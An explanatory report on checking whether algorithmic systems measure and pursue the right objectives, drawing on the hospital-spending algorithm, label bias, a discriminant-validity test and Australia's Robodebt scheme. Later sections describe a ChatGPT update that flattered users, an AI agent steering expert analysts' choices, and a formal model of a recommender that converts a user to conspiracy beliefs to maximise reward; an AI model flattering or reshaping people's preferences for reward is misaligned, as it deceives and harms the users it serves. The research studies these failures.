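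A measure should first be reliable, giving similar results for similar cases. A New York teacher with over 26 years of experience scored 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next on a statistical measure of teaching quality, though his teaching is very unlikely to have changed that much. Britain's Universal Credit system added up a claimant's wages over a month that began when the person applied. Somebody paid £1,000 on 30 March and another £1,000 on 29 April could appear to earn £2,000 a month and lose benefits. The developers could have found this by rerunning the calculation with a different start date.

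Jacobs and Wallach list seven aspects of validity. These five are the most useful for checking a system in use:

| Type of validity | Question | Data needed | How to repeat the test during operation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Content | Does the measure cover every relevant part of the concept, and nothing else? | A written definition of the concept and a list of what goes into the measure | Have staff and users compare the two whenever rules or services change |
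| Convergent | Does it agree with other sound measures of the same concept? | A second measure of the same cases | Measure a random sample both ways every few months |
| Discriminant | Does it track something that it shouldn't? | A record of the unwanted quantity | Recalculate the relationship as new cases arrive |
| Predictive | Does it predict related facts that played no part in building it? | Other records about the same people | Link scores to those records each year |
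| Consequential | What happens when people act on it? | Outcomes and complaints, including those of people the system turned down | Follow up a sample of everyone the system scored |

Testing content validity requires no statistics. According to *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026), Britain's Department for Work and Pensions wanted to detect fraud but used any inaccuracy in a claim as its proxy. A benefits officer could have noticed by reading this definition that it includes honest mistakes.

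Convergent validity is harder to interpret. If a new measure agrees perfectly with an old one, the organisation probably doesn't need the new one, but if the two differ, people will suspect the new one. An investigator will often learn more from looking into a few cases where the measures disagree than from the overall correlation. In one such case, an American teacher got a low score from a statistical model despite excellent reviews from her principal, her colleagues and her pupils' parents.

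Discriminant validity requires a measure to correlate with a different concept only as much as the concepts themselves are related. For example, tests of social intelligence correlate highly with tests of mental alertness, according to *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (2022). This makes it hard to show that social intelligence tests measure a separate ability.

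Predictive validity differs from ordinary accuracy because it has to be measured against something other than the variable that developers trained the model to predict.

Developers can run most of these tests before launch, but they can only guess at the consequences until people are using the system. Jacobs and Wallach describe a kitchen designer who sets a worktop's height from the owner's standing height. The measurement may be accurate, but the worktop will be useless to an owner who uses a wheelchair.

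Researchers now apply the same tests to AI models that grade other models' answers, as in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025). A company that uses such a grader to monitor its chatbot has two measures to validate, because the grader's scores are also proxies.

### The hospital algorithm and its target

The algorithm that chose patients for extra care is the best-documented case of an objective that missed its purpose. Obermeyer and colleagues tested it with one condition:

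average Y for Black patients with score R = average Y for White patients with score R

If Y is the next year's spending, the condition roughly holds at every score, so the algorithm passed that achievement check, but the condition fails if Y is health. The researchers exposed the problem just by changing Y. Leaving race out of the inputs, as the developers had done, did not prevent it.

The difference in health was large. At the same score, Black patients' blood pressure was 5.7 mmHg higher and their average blood sugar, measured as glycated haemoglobin, was 0.6 percentage points higher. Based on earlier medical studies, differences of that size imply differences in death rates of 7.6% and 30%, respectively. Black patients also had less spending on surgery and specialists and more on emergency visits and dialysis.

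Jacobs and Wallach use the case to illustrate several kinds of validity. Spending had poor content validity because it reflects access to care as well as health, and poor predictive validity because patients with the same predicted spending were not equally healthy. However, it would have looked valid in a simple test of convergent validity, because sicker patients cost more on average, so spending and health are highly correlated across all patients.

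The researchers then trained three new models on the same patients and the same inputs, changing only the target. This table describes the 3% of patients whom each model put at highest risk:

| Target | Share of all spending | Share of avoidable spending | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Total spending | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
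| Avoidable spending (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The share of Black patients nearly doubles from the first row to the last, although the models differ by less than five percentage points on each of the three outcomes. A manager comparing their accuracy might therefore have thought that the choice of target hardly mattered. The best target depends on the hospital's purpose. Avoidable spending would be best for preventing emergencies and chronic conditions for reaching the sickest patients, while total spending is best only for finding expensive patients.

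These results are from 2019 and describe the algorithm before its manufacturer began working with the researchers on a better target. Obermeyer told a reporter, in an article in the AI Incident Database, that the trouble lay in how the whole system approached the problem and was not limited to one algorithm or company.

Medicare Advantage, in which the US government pays private insurers to cover mainly older people, still based its payments on past spending in 2025, according to Managed Healthcare Executive (2025). Researchers used data on more than 4.3 million people to test two corrections. One changed the formula so that payments for certain racial and ethnic groups met a "fair spending" target, and the other adjusted the payments afterwards. Both corrections still predict spending, so somebody has to decide what level of spending is fair.

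### Five ways that labels mislead

Spending was a poor measure of need, but past decisions can also make a proxy misleading. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) identifies five sources of bias in the outcomes that models learn to predict. It uses Y* for the outcome people care about and Y for the one in the data.

For example, staff at a child-protection hotline decide whether to investigate each call, with help from a model that predicts the risk to the child. Y* is harm to the child, and Y is whether somebody calls about the same child again within six months.

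- *Measurement error*: some children come to harm and nobody calls, while other calls are mistaken.
- *Intervention effects*: an investigation may lead to help that lowers the risk, so a child who was in danger looks safe in the data.
- *Selective labels*: nobody sees what would have happened to an investigated child without the investigation.
- *Selection bias*: staff investigated some kinds of family more often than others, so the data for each decision come from an unrepresentative group.
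- *Confounding*: the caller sounded frightened, which influenced the decision and also says something about the danger, but nobody recorded it.

Measurement error can occur in any system, but the other four arise only where a decision affects the outcome. They don't arise in a model that estimates the calories in a photographed meal, because the calories stay the same whatever anyone decides.

Guerdan and colleagues divide the developers' work into two models. The *measurement model* links Y to Y*, often only through an unstated assumption that they are the same, as in five of the methods for combining human and machine judgement that the researchers reviewed. The *prediction model* then forecasts the result. Developers can test the prediction model on new data, but they cannot test the measurement model that way because they have no record of Y*.

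Suppose 10% of children come to harm in each of two districts, but people report 80% of the harm in one and 50% in the other. A model that forecasts reports perfectly will put the risk at 8% in the first district and 5% in the second. It will pass every accuracy check against reports, but the hotline will send too few investigators to the second district.

Guerdan and colleagues recommend several ways to check the measurement model. One is to train a model on one proxy and test it on others, as in the hospital study. Another is a *sensitivity analysis*, which calculates how wrong an assumption would have to be to change the conclusion. If people in the first district report 80% of the harm, the second district is really safer only if people there report more than half of it. Local doctors and teachers may be able to judge whether that is plausible, even if they can't give an exact figure.

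They also describe the *Oracle Test*, a thought experiment from earlier research on child protection. Developers imagine that their model predicts the proxy perfectly, then list the concerns that would remain. Even with a perfect forecast of credit scores, for example, CarCorp would not have known which dealer wanted which customer. The test requires almost no resources, so an organisation could repeat it at every review.

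### A statistical test for the wrong target

Analysts often check discriminant validity by comparing correlations, but they have no agreed rule for how high a correlation is too high. Coston proposes a formal test. The organisation names one or more *permissible proxies*, which are reasonable substitutes for the outcome it cannot observe, and an *impermissible proxy*, which the model should not be predicting. A law school that wants students who will thrive might choose first-year grades, final grades and passing the bar exam as permissible proxies, and race as the impermissible proxy. For a tool that diagnoses depression, the impermissible proxy might be chronic pain, because the two conditions may need different treatment.

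Race can be related to later grades because of past inequality, so even a valid model may predict it to some extent. The test therefore requires only that the model predict the permissible proxies better than the impermissible one. It works like this:

1. Choose the proxies, and all the models to be compared, before looking at any results.
2. Set aside some people with known outcomes. For each outcome separately, use their data to convert the model's scores into probabilities that fit that outcome.
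3. For everyone else, calculate the *loss* for each outcome, such as −ln(p), where p is the probability given to what actually happened. A lower loss means a better prediction.
4. Rank each person's losses from lowest to highest, and average the ranks of the impermissible proxy. With three permissible proxies, the average would be 2.5 if the model predicted all four outcomes equally well.
5. Shuffle the losses within each person many times to see how often chance produces an average at least as high as the real one. If this happens less than 5% of the time, the model passes.

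If there is only one permissible proxy, the analyst subtracts its loss from the impermissible proxy's loss for each person and tests whether the differences tend to be positive. An analyst who tests several models or several impermissible proxies has to use stricter thresholds. A model that fails the test is not necessarily flawed, because the sample may have been too small.

Coston tried the test on data about American law students, 93% of whom were white. A simple model used admission test scores and undergraduate grades to predict who would get above-median first-year grades. It passed for gender but failed badly for race, because race was the best-predicted of the four outcomes for 91% of people. Coston also trained a second version to hide race, and it failed too, even though its scores correlated less with race than with any permissible proxy.

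The second failure is weaker evidence than it seems. After step 2, a score with no information about race would give everyone a 93% chance of being white, and its average loss would be about 0.25. A score with no information about first-year grades would have an average loss of 0.69, since half of the students are above the median. Race would therefore look easier to predict because nearly everyone in the data was white. The conversion in step 2 does not remove this distortion, although Coston argues that it prevents base rates from distorting the comparison. The finding about the simple model has better support, because the model's AUROC, which doesn't depend on how common each group is, was 0.89 for race and 0.63 for first-year grades. An operator could improve the test by measuring how far each loss falls below that of a constant guess.

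Coston also tested COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate a defendant's risk of reoffending. The permissible proxy was another arrest within two years. COMPAS failed when the impermissible proxy was being under 25, and narrowly failed when the impermissible proxy was being Black (p = 0.0255, with a threshold of 0.025). Far fewer defendants were under 25 than were arrested again, so base rates probably affected the result for age too.

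Coston describes the test as necessary but not sufficient, so a model could pass and still have the wrong target. For example, a model could pass by predicting arrests, even though arrests depend partly on where the police patrol. The hospital algorithm might well have passed with spending as the permissible proxy and race as the impermissible one, since it predicted spending well. If a model keeps failing with plenty of data, Coston recommends reconsidering the target before training new models. An organisation could repeat the test each year as new outcomes arrive, as long as it tightened the thresholds to account for the repeated testing.

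### When a language model chooses the target

Analysts now often ask language models to write their prediction code, and may let the models choose the target. In *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, Zhang and Coston (2026) tested 11 models from OpenAI and Anthropic on tasks in child protection, healthcare and job training. They gave each model a task description, an explanation of the variables and ten rows of data, and asked it to write the code.

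In each task, the right target was what would happen without the intervention, such as the risk to a child if the hotline did not investigate. A model trained on all the records predicts what happened under past decisions, so it underestimates the risk to children whom an investigation would help. If the records contain everything relevant that influenced those decisions, training only on people who did not receive the intervention solves this problem.

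In some prompts, the researchers gave no hint of this problem. In others, they explained in ordinary language how the intervention affects outcomes and how people would use the predictions. The table gives the share of responses with suitable code. The newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, were available in September 2026.

| Task | Older models, no hint | Older models, explanation | Newer models, no hint | Newer models, explanation |
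| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Child protection | 0% | 51% | 23% | 100% |
| Healthcare | 0% | 57% | 2% | 99% |
| Job training | 20% | 51% | 78% | 99% |

The newer models nearly always fixed the problem when given a short explanation. Without one, they often described the problem but didn't fix it. This happened in 57% of their child-protection responses, and most of those warned that the code did not estimate what the risk would be without an investigation. Somebody who ran the code without reading the accompanying text would miss that warning. The job-training results may be better because researchers have used those data for decades to teach and study this problem, so it was probably covered in the models' training data.

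The low scores without a hint are somewhat harsh, because those prompts never stated the target and a human analyst with the same instructions might also have predicted the recorded outcome. But real requests are often just as vague, and people don't reliably catch the mistake. Zhang and Coston cite an Anthropic study in which 92% of expert analysts chose the outcome measure that their AI agent had been randomly instructed to favour.

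The study covered only problems caused by past decisions and did not test whether language models detect a poor proxy. The healthcare task used spending as its outcome, so even a response the researchers scored as correct would have repeated the hospital algorithm's mistake.

### The regress of measures

Testing a measure usually requires another one that is closer to the purpose, but that one can be doubted too, and there seems to be no point at which the checking must end. Obermeyer and colleagues checked spending against diagnosed illnesses. But a patient has to see a doctor to get a diagnosis, so diagnoses also depend on access to care. Blood tests depend less on a doctor's opinion, but results exist only for patients who have been tested.

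However, a doubt about the second measure matters only if it could reverse the conclusion. At the threshold for automatic enrolment, Black patients had 26% more diagnosed conditions than White patients. The two groups could have been equally ill only if doctors over-diagnosed Black patients by about that much relative to White patients. Poor access to care probably left some of Black patients' illnesses undiagnosed, so the true gap may well have been larger.

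Several imperfect measures can also give much stronger evidence together than any one of them alone, as long as they have different weaknesses, so none of them has to be a gold standard. Suppose that three measures each classify 80% of high-need patients and 80% of low-need patients correctly, and that their errors are independent. Each measure is four times as likely (80% versus 20%) to indicate low need for a patient who has low need as for one who has high need. All three are 64 times as likely (4 × 4 × 4) to do so.

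Shared bias can remove most of this evidence. Suppose that 10% of patients hardly ever reach a clinic, whatever their health, and that all three measures indicate low need for them. A unanimous result of "low need" is then only about five times as likely for a patient with low need as for one with high need. Adding more measures of the same kind weakens the evidence further, and with ten, that ratio falls to about two. Ten measures that are each right 80% of the time would all be right only 11% of the time, so when all ten indicate low need, there is a good chance that the patient is one who rarely reaches a clinic.

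The same problem affects correlations. If two measures are the true value V plus errors E₁ and E₂ that are unrelated to V, then

covariance of the measures = var(V) + covariance of E₁ and E₂

A strong correlation can therefore come from either the truth or a shared error. Jacobs and Wallach warn that comparing COMPAS with other tools that also use arrests as a proxy for crime would give "a false sense of security". Guerdan and colleagues list statistical methods that combine several proxies without needing the true value for any case. These methods still require assumptions about the errors, such as that they are independent given the true value.

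An organisation should therefore choose measures that are likely to go wrong for different reasons. A hospital that already has two measures from insurance claims would learn more from a survey of patients at home than from a third claims measure. Organisations should also compare measures within groups as well as overall, because spending and health agreed well on average but diverged when the researchers compared Black and White patients.

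Checking can stop when the remaining doubts are too small to change the decision. More measurement won't settle a disagreement about the concept itself, such as when one doctor thinks the patients in greatest need are the sickest and another thinks they are those whose illness is easiest to prevent.

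## Finding out whether the purpose itself is right

To review a system's purpose, an organisation has to decide what makes a purpose right and listen for problems that its indicators cannot detect. Australia's government failed to do this for years with Robodebt, a welfare scheme that a public inquiry later examined.

### An automated search for welfare debts

From 2015, Australia's Department of Human Services tried to recover benefits from people it suspected of under-reporting their wages. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes the method. The department took a person's annual wages from tax records and divided them by 26 to get a fortnightly average. If the average was higher than the wages the person had reported for a fortnight on benefits, the department invited the person to show that they had not under-reported. It demanded repayment from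 those who failed to do so.

Suppose a student earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the other half, correctly reporting no wages. The average over the year is A$1,000 a fortnight, so the student appears to have hidden A$13,000. Averaging works for people with steady wages, but many people on benefits have irregular wages. According to the *Summary of the report*, in which the Attorney-General's Department condenses the inquiry's findings, officials had seldom used averaging before, and usually with the person's agreement and other evidence that the income was regular.

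The government measured success in money, and budgeted for savings of A$4.772 billion over eight financial years. The department also reported that about 80% of the letters it sent in the second half of 2016 had led to a debt. Critics called this a 20% error rate, but the true rate could have been much higher, because the department recorded a debt whenever somebody failed to disprove one. If the student had moved house and never received the letter, the false debt would have counted towards the 80%.

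### Four meanings of a right purpose

Calling a purpose right can mean that the body that commissioned the system would still intend it after learning the facts and thinking them over, that the people affected would endorse it, that the law permits it, or that it is morally justified. Each meaning calls for different evidence. An organisation can put the facts to the commissioning body, ask the people affected, or take legal advice, but the moral question needs argument as well as evidence.

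The four can disagree about a single aim, such as recovering very old debts. The Australian government used to have six years to sue for a social security debt. Parliament removed that limit in 2016, so the elected body intended the change and the law permitted it. Many of the people affected would probably have objected, since Robodebt went back to 2010–11 and few people keep payslips that long. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), the public inquiry, recommended restoring the limit because it saw no reason to treat benefit recipients differently from other debtors. A defender of the change could reply that money paid by mistake belongs to the public no matter how long ago it was paid.

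It can be hard to establish even what the commissioning body wants. A Cabinet committee approved Robodebt on 25 March 2015 after receiving a proposal that did not mention averaging and promised "no change to how income is assessed or overpayments calculated". Its approval is therefore poor evidence that ministers wanted the scheme the department built. But some ministers kept defending the scheme after the press criticised averaging, so they might have approved it even if the proposal had mentioned averaging.

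A scheme can also be lawful without being morally justified. Officials had told the responsible minister that the proposal needed new legislation. If Parliament had passed that legislation, the scheme would have been lawful, but the student would still have had to repay benefits they had needed and claimed honestly.

### What measurements can settle

Measurements alone cannot show that a purpose is wrong. In the eighteenth century, the philosopher David Hume complained that writers slide from statements about what is to statements about what ought to be without explaining the step. One argument against Robodebt runs as follows:

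1. In a 2014 analysis by the department, just over 95% of the debts calculated by averaging differed from the amounts calculated by hand.
2. The government should not demand money from people without good evidence that they owe it.
3. Therefore, the government should not base its demands on averaging alone.

The second statement is not a measurement, and anyone who rejects it can accept the first and still deny the third. If a survey found that 90% of Australians agreed with the second statement, that would only add another fact, and the argument would still need another premise, such as that the government ought to do what most Australians want.

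However, people usually support a purpose partly because of what they believe about the world, and data can show that those beliefs are false. The case for Robodebt depended on at least three:

- *A yearly average is close to what people earned each fortnight.* The 2014 analysis was evidence against this, although some of the 95% may have been only slightly wrong.
- *People who owe nothing will reply and correct the mistake.* In a pilot in 2015, about 60% of people did not respond to the department's attempts to contact them, a much higher share than officials had assumed in the budget.
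- *The scheme will save billions.* It saved an estimated A$406 million, about 9% of the budgeted figure, and cost A$971 million.

The department had the first two results before its online system went live in July 2016. The third result alone would have given a minister who cared only about the budget a good reason to stop. A minister who believed people must repay what they owe, whatever it costs to collect, could have dismissed the third result but would still have needed a method that identified real debts.

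People can check beliefs like these only if someone has written them down. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that departments document the assumptions behind the savings they expect from such schemes and the sources of their data.

### Channels for unexpected news

Operators choose indicators for the problems they expect. They learn about other problems mostly from people, and each way of hearing from people leaves some of them out:

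| Channel | People it reaches | People it misses | How to make the reports reviewable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Complaints | Those who notice a problem and have the time and confidence to report it | Those who assume the decision is correct or fear the organisation | Classify complaints by cause and track the number per 1,000 decisions |
| Appeals | Those who contest a decision, often with a lawyer's or charity's help | Those who give up or pay | Log the reason for every overturned decision, and send any that rejects the system's legal basis to senior managers |
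| Incident reports | Users and professionals who witness a distinct harmful event | Those harmed slowly, or in ways that nobody connects with the system | Compare how often each kind of event occurs with its usual rate |
| Staff dissent | Employees who see many cases | Temporary staff and those who fear for their jobs | Require a written answer to each concern, and count how many people raise it independently |
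| Fieldwork | Those whom researchers visit, including some who would never complain | Those in places that nobody visits | Visit a random sample and ask everyone the same open questions |
| Citizens' panels | A cross-section of the public, including non-users | Those who decline to take part, and small groups | Publish the panel's reasons and set a date for a reply |

Fieldwork is probably the most neglected of these. The people who did not respond in the Robodebt pilot were unlikely to complain or appeal, so somebody would have had to go and find them. The Royal Commission recommended that senior executives spend time in front-line jobs. CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, advises organisations to combine monitoring software with teams who can assess and respond to the people affected. It also says that if a system deviates from its goals, the system's developers should reconsider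 how they formulated the problem.

If a complaint form only lets people say that the department miscalculated a debt, they have nowhere to object that the department should not make people disprove a debt at all. Staff will also miss that objection if they sort complaints into categories taken from the system's objective, so they need a category for complaints about the objective itself.

Citizens' panels can consider the aim directly. In *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) say the first decision the public should share in is whether to build an AI system at all. They note that the best solution may not involve technology. Most people affected are not experts, so they would need time to deliberate, or advocates with technical knowledge.

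Deciding how much weight to give each group is harder. A panel of 50 randomly chosen Australian adults would probably have included only one or two people whom Robodebt had pursued. Organisers could invite more of them, but the panel might then under-represent taxpayers. Bachmann and colleagues think people should decide these weights democratically too. Their work is conceptual and doesn't test whether panels reach better decisions.

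### Adding up individual reports

A single bad experience with a system may be a fluke. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2025) proposes collecting reports about one system from anyone it affects, combining them over time, and acting when certain patterns appear. Existing AI incident databases mostly collect news stories about many systems, so they reveal little about how any one system behaves.

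Dai and colleagues argue that organisations often resolve reports one at a time and miss the patterns across them. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, for example, passes each complaint to the company concerned, which has to respond. Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement or legislation that resulted from patterns in those complaints, although academics have found worrying trends in them.

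American health agencies, by contrast, look for patterns in reports of possible vaccine side effects. Early in the COVID-19 vaccination campaign, doctors noticed cases of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, and thought it might be common among vaccinated people generally. Researchers who later analysed the combined reports found that the extra risk seemed limited to younger men. Dai and colleagues think breaking the reports down by age and sex from the start would have revealed this sooner.

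Such analysis has to allow for some groups reporting more readily than others. If only people who have suffered harm send reports, then for any two groups

ratio of reports per person = ratio of harm rates × ratio of reporting rates

where the reporting rate is the share of harmed people who report. Suppose a bank has 10,000 loan applicants from one district, of whom 300 report unfair treatment, and 40,000 from elsewhere, of whom 400 do. Reports are three times as common in the district (3% against 1%). If harmed people there are at most twice as likely to report as harmed people elsewhere, then harm must be at least 1.5 times as common. If they could be three times as likely to report, the figures are consistent with no difference in harm. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (2025), an earlier paper on finding groups that a system harms disproportionately, also builds assumptions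 about how far reporting rates can vary into its method.

The developer, an outside organization or a customer could run the scheme. A developer knows when it changed the system and can fix it, but might ignore embarrassing reports or define the system too narrowly. An outside charity or government agency sees little beyond the reports and cannot change the system, but it can apply legal or public pressure. A customer, such as a hospital that buys note-taking software, falls between the two. Dai and colleagues know of no public scheme of this kind for AI in mainstream use.

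Social media sometimes does a similar job by accident. When an OpenAI update made ChatGPT flatter its users in April 2025, complaints spread on Twitter and the company withdrew the update within about a week. Dai and colleagues suggest that likes and retweets worked as a crude way of adding up the complaints. Around the same time, people on Reddit described severe mental health crises that seemed to involve ChatGPT, but no change followed as quickly. The researchers acknowledge that this problem was probably harder to fix, but they also think Reddit presented it as a series of individual stories. People could easily joke about the flattery, but a dull fault that affects only a few people may never attract attention.

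Most of the researchers' examples concern how a system behaves, so a scheme like this would not automatically reveal a mistaken purpose. It could if the form allowed free text and someone looked for objections to the purpose.

### How long the Robodebt warnings went unheeded

Warnings about Robodebt came through nearly every channel. The Department of Social Services was responsible for benefits law, and the Department of Human Services ran the scheme. The government announced on 19 November 2019 that it would no longer raise debts based solely on averaging, and closed the scheme on 30 June 2020. The dates below come from the Attorney-General's Department's summary.

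| Date | Warning | Response | Time until the announcement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Late 2014 | A Social Services lawyer advised that averaged debts might not be consistent with the law | Human Services officials removed references to averaging from the proposal | About 5 years |
| Early 2016 | A compliance officer told her managers that the process missed information needed to investigate debts | She wrote to the head of the department in January 2017, who did not engage with her concerns | More than 3½ years |
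| December 2016 | Public complaints gathered momentum | Officials made the process easier to use, kept averaging, and countered critics in the media | Nearly 3 years |
| 8 March 2017 | A tribunal ruled that averaging was not sufficient evidence of a debt | The department neither appealed nor stopped | 2 years 8 months |
| 20 July 2017 | A senior barrister criticised the scheme's legal basis at a conference | The head of the department received a summary that evening and did nothing of substance | 2 years 4 months |
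| 14 August 2018 | A law firm sent Social Services unfavourable draft advice | Officials never had it finalised | 15 months |
| 27 March 2019 | Government lawyers advised that a woman suing over her debt had good prospects | Officials took five months to brief the Solicitor-General, who advised in September that averaging was unlawful | Nearly 8 months |

The tribunal heard appeals from individuals. Professor Terry Carney, who made the March 2017 decision, told The Canberra Times in *Like reading your own obituary* that it was "a simple issue". The official who ran the department's internal reviews admitted she had never read the ruling, according to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023). By not appealing, the department accepted its loss in one case and carried on with the others. The Royal Commission recommended a system for bringing such rulings to senior officials'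 attention and publishing those with wider implications.

The department also responded to deaths case by case. By July 2017, the minister knew of at least two people who had died by suicide and whose families thought the scheme had been a factor. Individual deaths may have led to reviews of those cases, but neither department substantively reviewed the scheme as a result.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates federal agencies, had the best chance to stop the scheme. In January 2017, the office began an investigation that explicitly covered whether the scheme was lawful. At a meeting on 16 January, Social Services officials did not mention the 2014 legal advice. They handed it over on 1 March, with the false explanation that Human Services had since adjusted the process. The National Anti-Corruption Commission later cleared four people but found that one official had intentionally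 misled the Ombudsman and that another had misled Social Services while preparing the 2015 proposal.

The Ombudsman's report of April 2017 criticised the scheme's planning and communication but did not resolve whether the scheme was lawful. According to The Canberra Times' *Doubts over robodebt lawfulness should have been obvious*, the Royal Commission found that the report had given the scheme "a veneer of legitimacy" and done more harm than good. The 2017 report's wording was so unclear that the National Anti-Corruption Commission, writing in 2026, still described it as a finding that the scheme complied with the law. In March 2019 the Ombudsman removed a section on legality from a second report after the department's new head objected.

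In early 2017 the department renamed the programme, added a manual step before staff used averaging to calculate a debt, and suspended averaging for some reviews until August. These changes were single-loop learning, because they made the process work better without changing what it did. In the three financial years from July 2017, the department still used averaging to calculate between 52% and 66% of debts. The Australian Government's response to the inquiry notes that most of the people targeted were targeted after early 2017. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* puts the number of victims at more than 500,000.

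The scheme failed in all three ways. It missed its savings objective, and the debts it calculated were a poor proxy for real overpayments. Whether its purpose was also wrong depends on how one states it. Few people would object to recovering real debts. The Royal Commission was more critical of the drive to find savings in a system meant to support people in need, and recommended designing policies primarily around those people.

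### Systems that change what people want

Robodebt's victims knew they disliked it, but people may come to like a system because it has changed them, and then neither complaints nor satisfaction scores would reveal a problem. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies this possibility mathematically. In the paper, θ stands for everything about a person that affects how they judge events, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. A reward function R_θ gives the value that a person in state θ places on each of the system's actions, and those actions can also change θ.

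In their example, an AI system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. Bob doesn't want to see them, and values seeing one at −100. Seeing one turns him into a believer, and he then values each further one at +100. Suppose the system makes one choice a week for ten weeks, and Bob values a week without a conspiracy theory at zero.

| | Judged by Bob as he is that week | Judged by Bob's original preferences |
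| --- | --- | --- |
| Week 1, shown a conspiracy theory | −100 | −100 |
| Each week from 2 to 10, shown another | +100 | −100 |
| Total for ten weeks | +800 | −1,000 |
| Total if left alone for ten weeks | 0 | 0 |

A dashboard of weekly satisfaction would show a bad start followed by nine excellent weeks. Over three weeks or more, converting Bob produces a higher total than not converting him, so a system trained to maximise that total would learn to convert him. Yet Bob, as he was when he signed up, would have condemned every one of those weeks. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems that learn from clicks over time maximise a total like the one in the left-hand column.

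Using Bob's original preferences throughout has its own problems. If Bob had started as a believer, the system would try to keep him one, even if he later had doubts. The researchers also describe Derek, whose greatest ambition is to be a poet but who would hate the life once he had it. A system that served his original ambition would encourage him to become a poet and keep him one even though he was unhappy.

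They compare eight possible objectives and find faults in all of them. One judges everything by the person's final preferences, so it rewards any influence that leaves the person content. Another makes the system consider only the next step, but this can favour clickbait, which pleases people at once and loses their trust later. The most cautious objective allows the system to act only if every version of the person would judge the result at least as good as having no system. Under this objective, the system can only do nothing for Bob. That is the right answer in his case, but the same objective would rule out many useful systems.

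A tutor who persuades a reluctant reader to try novels, which the reader comes to love, could produce the same satisfaction numbers. Most people would approve of the tutor but not of the system that converted Bob. The difference lies in what people think of the change and how it came about, so an organisation cannot tell from satisfaction data alone which case it has.

These deliberately simple examples prove that each objective can fail, but not how often real systems change people in this way. To investigate that, an organisation can ask new users what they would not want the system to do to them, then ask again a year later. Carroll and colleagues define influence by comparison with how people would have changed without the system, so a randomised holdout would help to measure it. Somebody would still have to judge whether the influence was acceptable. The users' original answers would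 be important evidence but not decisive, since people sometimes change their minds for good reasons.

### Do monitors have a mandate?

One could reasonably object that the people who monitor a system should not question its purpose. Voters elect governments to choose policies, and owners are entitled to decide what their companies are for, but an analyst has neither authority. An analyst who dislikes a policy could also present a political opinion as a technical finding, and managers who expect this may give analysts less access to data.

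The usual reply is that monitors can report a problem without deciding what to do about it. Robodebt supports this, because the ministers who approved it did not have the facts. An official who told them about averaging would have helped them exercise their mandate. The Royal Commission accepted that the minister for human services in 2017 believed he was bound by Cabinet's decision, but found that he could still have investigated the problems and raised his concerns with a more senior minister.

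Dai and colleagues add a democratic argument. Consent to a government is ongoing, so citizens need ways to object while it is in power, and the people affected by an AI system similarly need a way to object after its release. The argument is stronger for software that a bank or hospital uses on people who had no say than for a private product that people can easily stop using.

Neither reporting nor staying silent is neutral. A monitor that reports has to choose what to include and how prominently, and others can use its silence to deflect criticism, as ministers and officials did with the Ombudsman's first report. A monitor can limit its influence by separating what it measured from what it thinks should follow, and by saying in what sense a purpose may be wrong. If it says a policy may be unlawful and includes the advice it received, others can check the claim, but it is no better placed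 than anyone else to judge whether the policy is cruel. It can pass on evidence for that judgement, such as what the people affected said, and leave the decision to whoever has the authority to change the objective.

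## Deciding when to repair the system and when to change its objective

Whoever has authority over a system needs to know whether the system or its objective is at fault before choosing a response. Retraining a model built to predict the wrong thing only makes it better at that task, and an organisation that changes its objective because a data feed broke may throw away a good objective.

### From signal to response

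The operators first need to confirm that the signal is real by checking the data and collecting fresh cases. The cases that set off an alarm tend to exaggerate the problem, because only an unusually bad batch sets one off. On the weekly control chart described earlier, an alarm requires seven errors in 20 cases, or 35%, even if the true error rate has risen only from 10% to 15%. A new random sample doesn't have this bias.

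They can then look for the failed link. In the hospital programme, to check the system, they would compare predicted with actual spending. To check the objective, they would compare spending with health, and to help check the purpose, they would ask patients what they most need. They should make all three checks even if they find a fault early, because several links can fail together, as they did in Robodebt.

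| What the operators find | What has probably failed | Response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fresh cases look normal, or somebody changed how staff record the data | The monitoring | Correct the data and keep watching |
| The indicator is worse on fresh cases | The system | Repair it by fixing an input, retraining, or going back to an earlier version |
| Errors are concentrated in one group or one kind of use | The system, for those cases | Restrict it to the cases it handles well until someone repairs it |
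| The indicator is good, but independent measures of the purpose are getting worse | The objective | Revise the objective |
| The system does what its owners want, but a court, the people affected or the commissioning body rejects the aim | The purpose | Retire the system, or start again from a new purpose |
| After repairs and revisions, people still do no better than a randomised holdout group | The whole approach | Retire the system |

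When the harm is serious and nobody yet knows the cause, whether to suspend the system during the investigation depends on what would replace it. Suppose a system decides 1,000 cases a week, its error rate has risen to 15%, and the investigation will take six weeks. Handing the work to staff would avoid about 180 errors if they get 12% of cases wrong, but add about 300 if they get 20% wrong. An operator can make this comparison only if somebody has measured how well the fallback works.

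### Triggers and review dates

A trigger fixed in advance specifies a quantity, a threshold, an action and the person who must take it. For example, a hospital might decide that if the error rate exceeds 12% in any month, the head of the department will return to the previous version within two days. Fixing the trigger in advance helps because people with a stake in the system can find reasons to discount a bad result once it arrives. Johnson and Pine's *Governing for Learning* describes how restoration programmes in conservation that lack triggers often collect data for years but learn nothing from them, because nobody has said what will change if the results differ from expectations.

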